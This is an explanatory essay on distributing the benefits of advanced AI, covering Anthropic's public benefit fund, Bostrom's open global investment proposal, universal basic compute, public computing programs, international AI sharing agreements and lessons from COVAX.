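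Nobody has comparable power over Anthropic's fund. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI now is, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people and a stated public purpose. This allows directors to be generous more than it requires them to be. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk. Musk offered so much that an ordinary company's directors could not have refused him merely because they thought he would run it badly, but directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered that.

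Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting this balance. In a listed company they need to own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A translator who had lost her job to Claude therefore could not take Anthropic to court over its public mission unless she owned enough of its shares.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, thinks that public benefit status helps outsiders understand the company's intentions and hold it accountable. Critics doubt that this is enough. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of "playing games" by courting the public while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund but wanted to see what it did before getting excited. His caution seems right for a fund less than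 two months old. Marcus is right that Anthropic is keeping control, but a gift this large would be odd if the company only wanted publicity, since a much smaller one would also have made headlines.

The fund's shares carry no votes while it holds them, according to thezvi. That prevents Anthropic's management from using the fund to vote for itself, but it also means the public would gain no influence over Anthropic's models if the fund's stake grew to 15 percent. By contrast, the founders can each sell or give away up to 98 percent of the stock they held at the offering and still keep their part in the founders' vote. Employees gain votes on certain matters roughly in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity.

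### Choosing who receives the money

Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, warns in The New Indian Express that charities tend to change their work to suit whoever has money, and that other causes may suffer. Much of the money from Anthropic's employees will probably go to AI safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where each dollar does the most good. Supporters would say that these causes were short of money before, and that donors who compare results do more good than those who give for recognition. But a few thousand people at one company would still decide how to spend tens of billions of dollars on the public's behalf.

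Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, recommended giving the shares directly to the public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. This would take the choice away from the company and give people votes if the shares became ordinary ones. But each US resident would receive only about two and a half shares, worth $235 at $95 each. Payments to people who had lost work because of AI could be far larger, but someone would have to decide who those people were. Wolfolds expects that to be harder than making the payments, since employers cut jobs for many reasons at once. She also thinks such payments should add to unemployment insurance and retraining rather than replace them.

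The fund's shares would be worth about $10 a person if they were divided among everyone in the world. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their purpose is to benefit humanity, and Daniela Amodei said in May that she wanted people everywhere to share in the prosperity AI creates. Their funds could spend money in any country, but neither company has promised a fixed part of it to people outside the United States. Anthropic recently gave $50 million to San Francisco, where it has its headquarters, though that money did not come from the fund.

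## Sharing use and ownership across the world

People outside the United States will get something from OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's fund only if the managers choose to give it. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. If they are right, companies have a duty to share those benefits. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have this duty.

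An opportunity to benefit is not enough to satisfy this claim, because someone with no electricity gains nothing from a free chatbot. The claim covers goods, services and money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat having a say in how companies and governments run the technology as a separate question.

### Five arguments and an inventor's objection

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh combine five arguments because some don't cover certain people or technologies. The argument from human rights starts with needs such as food, health care and schooling. If AI becomes the best available way to meet them, people in need can claim its help from their own governments and, if those fail, from whoever controls the technology. This claim is strong, but it lasts only until people have enough.

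Beneficence has no such limit. In its moderate form, it requires people to do something extraordinarily good when they can do so with little sacrifice. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, had obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while mothers and babies elsewhere died in difficult births. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its 1959 three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

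Two of the arguments are about fairness. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country, and neither chose where to be born. The rules of the world economy also keep many people poor, for example by protecting industries in rich countries, and technology companies profit from that economy.

The argument from knowledge fits AI most closely. Developers rely on centuries of mathematics, on public universities and on text by people all over the world. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people do not generally owe payment for benefits they merely receive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies are not passive recipients, because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. It is less clear that the companies owe something to everyone. A fisher on a remote island may have contributed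 nothing to a model. One reply is that nobody could work out who contributed what, but this is only a practical reason for including everyone.

Inventors and investors can object that they did the work and took the risks, and so have a special right to the rewards. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that some people may deserve more than others, and reject only an exclusive right. That answers anyone who wants to keep everything, but most of the disagreement is about how much companies owe, and the argument gives little guidance on this. For example, a company could offer a free chatbot worldwide, keep all its profits and claim to have met its obligation.

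### Shares for anyone who can buy them

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the risks of superintelligence, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and let people and governments everywhere buy their shares on the stock market. He presents this as a second-best plan that could start at once because it uses existing company law. A joint project of many governments might be fairer, but it would probably take years to negotiate and would be hard to protect from spies.

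His example has three classes of shares, all earning part of the profits. A class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone in the world might be allowed to buy class A shares, while classes B and C could be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders and other key parties could get class C shares. Each foreign country, including rivals of the United States, could hold up to perhaps 20 percent of the company.

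The shareholders who control a company could be entitled to only a small part of its profits. For illustration, if a company had 990 million class A shares and 10 million class C shares, the class C holders would own 1 percent of it but cast 91 percent of the votes.

The host government, presumably that of the United States, would promise not to nationalize the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. It would still regulate the company and could block unsafe products. If the plan favored a single company, the government might also subsidize it and hold back its competitors. Investors may doubt such promises, so Bostrom suggests putting some data centers in other countries. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys that would let enough of them, acting together, shut down the company's American data centers. The promises are meant to rule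 out measures like Sanders's plan to take half of every large AI company.

One objection to Bostrom's plan is that people without savings can't buy shares. At $95, one Anthropic share costs someone living on $3 a day about a month's income. Bostrom acknowledges the inequity but asks what the realistic alternative is. To compare his plan with a nationalized American project, he uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Even if all Americans had equal stakes in the national project, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96, because the other 95.8 percent of humanity would have nothing. He estimates that worldwide share ownership would have a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92.

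The arithmetic is right, but someone in Malawi with no savings would own almost nothing under either plan. The poorest half of humanity has only about 2 percent of the world's wealth. Compared with equal ownership by all Americans, open investment would mostly benefit richer people, in the US and abroad, and leave poor Americans with less. Bostrom's better answer is that governments, charities and religious organizations could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own. Their members or citizens could then decide how to use the votes.

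Bostrom also wants powerful people in many countries to own shares because they would then have a personal reason to defend the company against seizure. They would have the same reason to oppose heavy taxes on it, including taxes that would help the poor.

Anthropic was still private when he wrote in 2025. Its share offering has brought the world somewhat closer to his model, although the founders keep a majority of the votes on general matters. Foreign shareholders have no guarantee that they can use the company's products, as the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

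### Computing power for everyone, or for researchers

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Sam Altman wondered whether "universal basic compute" might make more sense than a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power that runs a future model, and could use it, sell it or donate it to something like cancer research. He did not say how large the share would be or who would pay for it.

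Existing public programs are far more modest. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, but the pilot has depended on agencies' existing budgets and contributions from companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated its initial capacity at the equivalent of about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 of those chips in a single Memphis data center in 2024.

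The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR permanent, according to AI Alliance's *Statement on Establishing the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)*. But even the full $2.6 billion for NAIRR would equal 0.3 percent of Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases.

California's version is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, set up a group to plan it and asked for a report by January 1, 2027, but provided no money to build it.

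India offers wider access through the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years and spends part of it subsidizing computing for startups, researchers and students. By late 2025 it offered about 38,000 chips, most in private companies' data centers, at an average of around 75 cents an hour. But most public computing programs are in high-income countries, and GovAI warns that they may reinforce inequality between countries.

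### Dividing 1,000 hours among 100 people

Altman would let people sell their computing power, which could change who uses it. Suppose 100 people have 1,000 hours of computing to share each month. Ten are rich and earn $6,000 a month, 40 earn $900, and 50 are poor and earn $80. Everyone spends 1 percent of their income on computing.

If the hours are sold, the group spends $1,000 and the price settles at $1 an hour. If they are divided equally, each person gets 10 hours. If officials divide them by need, they might give the most to people who have no doctor, teacher or lawyer nearby, for example 14 hours to each poor person, 7 to each middle-income person and 2 to each rich one.

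| Rule | Hours for each rich person | Hours for each middle-income person | Hours for each poor person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to pay | 60 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Equal shares, no resale | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Need, no resale | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Equal shares, then resale | 59.5 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Need, then resale | 59.4 | 9 | 0.9 |

Resale almost completely undoes the sharing of use. A poor person who receives 10 hours of computing sells about nine of them, because she has more urgent things to spend money on. But she earns about $9.20, which raises her income by more than a tenth. If officials had divided the hours by need, she would earn about $13.20. Universal basic compute with free resale is therefore mostly a cash payment whose value depends on the price of computing.

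This result does not depend much on the assumption that people spend 1 percent of their income on computing. If everyone spent 10 percent, the poor person would still keep only 1.7 of her 10 hours, though she could sell the rest for about $92.

A ban on resale would keep the hours with the people who received them, but people without an internet connection could not use theirs. The 50 poor people might do better to pool their 500 hours for a clinic or a model in their own language. If early use of AI brings lasting advantages, pooling would also let them keep some of those advantages, while selling the hours would pass the advantages to richer buyers.

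Companies could instead charge less in poor countries. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average monthly income in low-income countries. But users in rich countries could hide their location to get the lower price, and companies that already lose money may not want to cut prices.

### What one country could share with another

GovAI distinguishes three motives governments have for sharing AI: helping poorer countries grow, helping them develop technology without depending on others, and advancing the sharing country's own interests. These motives favor different kinds of sharing.

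| What a country shares | What it does for the recipient | Security risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Pays for whatever people need most | Low | Donors often fail to pay, and recipients still depend on foreign AI |
| Access to models | Provides useful AI without the cost of developing it | Criminals or hostile states may misuse it | The supplier can usually withdraw it |
| Computing power, data and skills | Helps the country build its own AI | More developers may build dangerous systems | Each resource is of little use without the others |

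Money is the safest thing to share, but rich countries have a poor record of giving it. The United Nations asks them to spend 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid, but only five of 31 did in 2023. GovAI suggests a group of governments could instead buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally, so payments would rise with the companies' success.

Sharing access to models often benefits the supplier too. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which finances purchases of American goods, approved nearly $8 million for foreign buyers of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. That is a tiny sum, but the United States and China both want other countries to use their technology, which could lead them to provide much more. A supplier could also require recipients to follow safety rules. The "Atoms for Peace" program of the 1950s similarly offered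 countries civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons.

Sharing could make an AI race safer or more dangerous. A country that expects a share of the winner's profits loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety. But if the leader shares technology, a country that was too far behind to compete may decide it can win after all. This is an argument for sharing money with rivals but being more careful about sharing the means to build frontier models.

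Suppliers can reduce the risk of misuse by keeping models on their own servers, or by having cloud companies check whether customers are training something dangerous. But these controls also make recipients more dependent on suppliers. A health service that relied on a shared model could end up worse off than before if the supplier cut it off during a trade dispute. Releasing the model's weights openly would prevent such a cutoff, but nobody could then recall a dangerous model.

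### New Delhi and Geneva

Governments have agreed that they should share AI, but not on how much. At India's AI summit in February 2026, 88 countries and international organizations adopted the New Delhi Declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), but India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund.

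The endorsers "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which the declaration describes as "voluntary and non-binding". The declaration does not commit any country to a set amount of money or computing power. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran all endorsed it, which suggests that it required little of them.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. The meeting was for exchanging ideas, so it could not oblige anyone to pay. The co-chairs found growing agreement that countries should build "capacity, not access alone", according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In practice, capacity means computing power, data and skills, which also raise the most serious security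 concerns.

Organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. According to ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most others prioritized safety. In its statement to the Dialogue (2026), the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a global fund for AI. A report he issued in 2025 suggested an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion, or at most about 37 cents per person worldwide. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

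### What COVAX promised and delivered

Governments tried something similar with Covid-19 vaccines. In 2020 the World Health Organization and two vaccine alliances, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX to buy vaccines jointly for the whole world. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX planned to supply every country in proportion to its population until it could vaccinate 20 percent of its people, and then to give priority to countries in greater need.

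COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth in mid-January 2022, and had still delivered slightly fewer than 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. But the program still prevented many deaths in the poorer countries, 2.7 million by an estimate that Gavi cites.

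COVAX struggled mainly because rich countries had bought much of the early supply directly from manufacturers before it had enough money to compete. It also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and in the spring of 2021 India held back exports to deal with its own outbreak. Rich countries later donated doses they did not need, often with little notice and close to their expiry date. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly for that reason.

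A shared pool of AI chips could fail in much the same way. The largest companies have already ordered computing power years ahead, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Donors might also hand over old chips that use too much electricity to be worth running. A pool would be more likely to work if members paid before a shortage, bought from several countries and got exporters to promise in advance to keep delivering.

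Open-weight models avoid part of this problem, because an extra copy costs almost nothing and no factory has to make it. Users still need chips and electricity to run them.

### People without records

Even if computing power and models reach a poor country, its poorest people may not benefit. Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that AI systems will increasingly help decide who gets credit, insurance, contracts and public benefits. Such systems work best with people who have a stable identity and a record of transactions that a computer can check. They would tend to exclude informal workers and small producers, who are numerous in Africa, Latin America and South Asia.

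A street vendor who deals in cash, for example, may have a sound business but no records to prove it. If an automated lender turns her down, she can't build a credit history by repaying a loan, which makes her next application harder. Refusals like this could exclude her from the economy long before a robot could do her work.

Lechuga López and Lara describe a best case in which a person's location no longer matters because everyone has expert help, and a worst case in which the world economy no longer needs most people in poor countries. Colonial powers depended on the labor of the people they exploited, but an economy run largely by AI might need only the land and minerals. They think something in between is most likely, with today's inequalities slowly deepening. Well-connected people in poor countries would do well while their poorer neighbors fell behind, so a program that shared AI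 with governments could benefit mainly the local elite.

The paper does not test this hypothesis with data, and digital systems have sometimes had the opposite effect. Since 2012, the Kenyan service M-Shwari has used phone and mobile-money records to lend to people who had no credit history. But it could lend only to people who had a phone and used it for payments, so the poorest were still the hardest to reach.

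A lack of records would also hinder the plans to share AI. Buying shares usually requires an account with a bank or broker. A program that gave everyone computing power would need to know who had already collected it, and the World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Schools and clinics could reach some of them without checking papers, as the chatbot lessons in Nigerian schools reached students without their own subscriptions. But someone would still have to decide which villages got the equipment, and those with the most influence in the capital might well come first.
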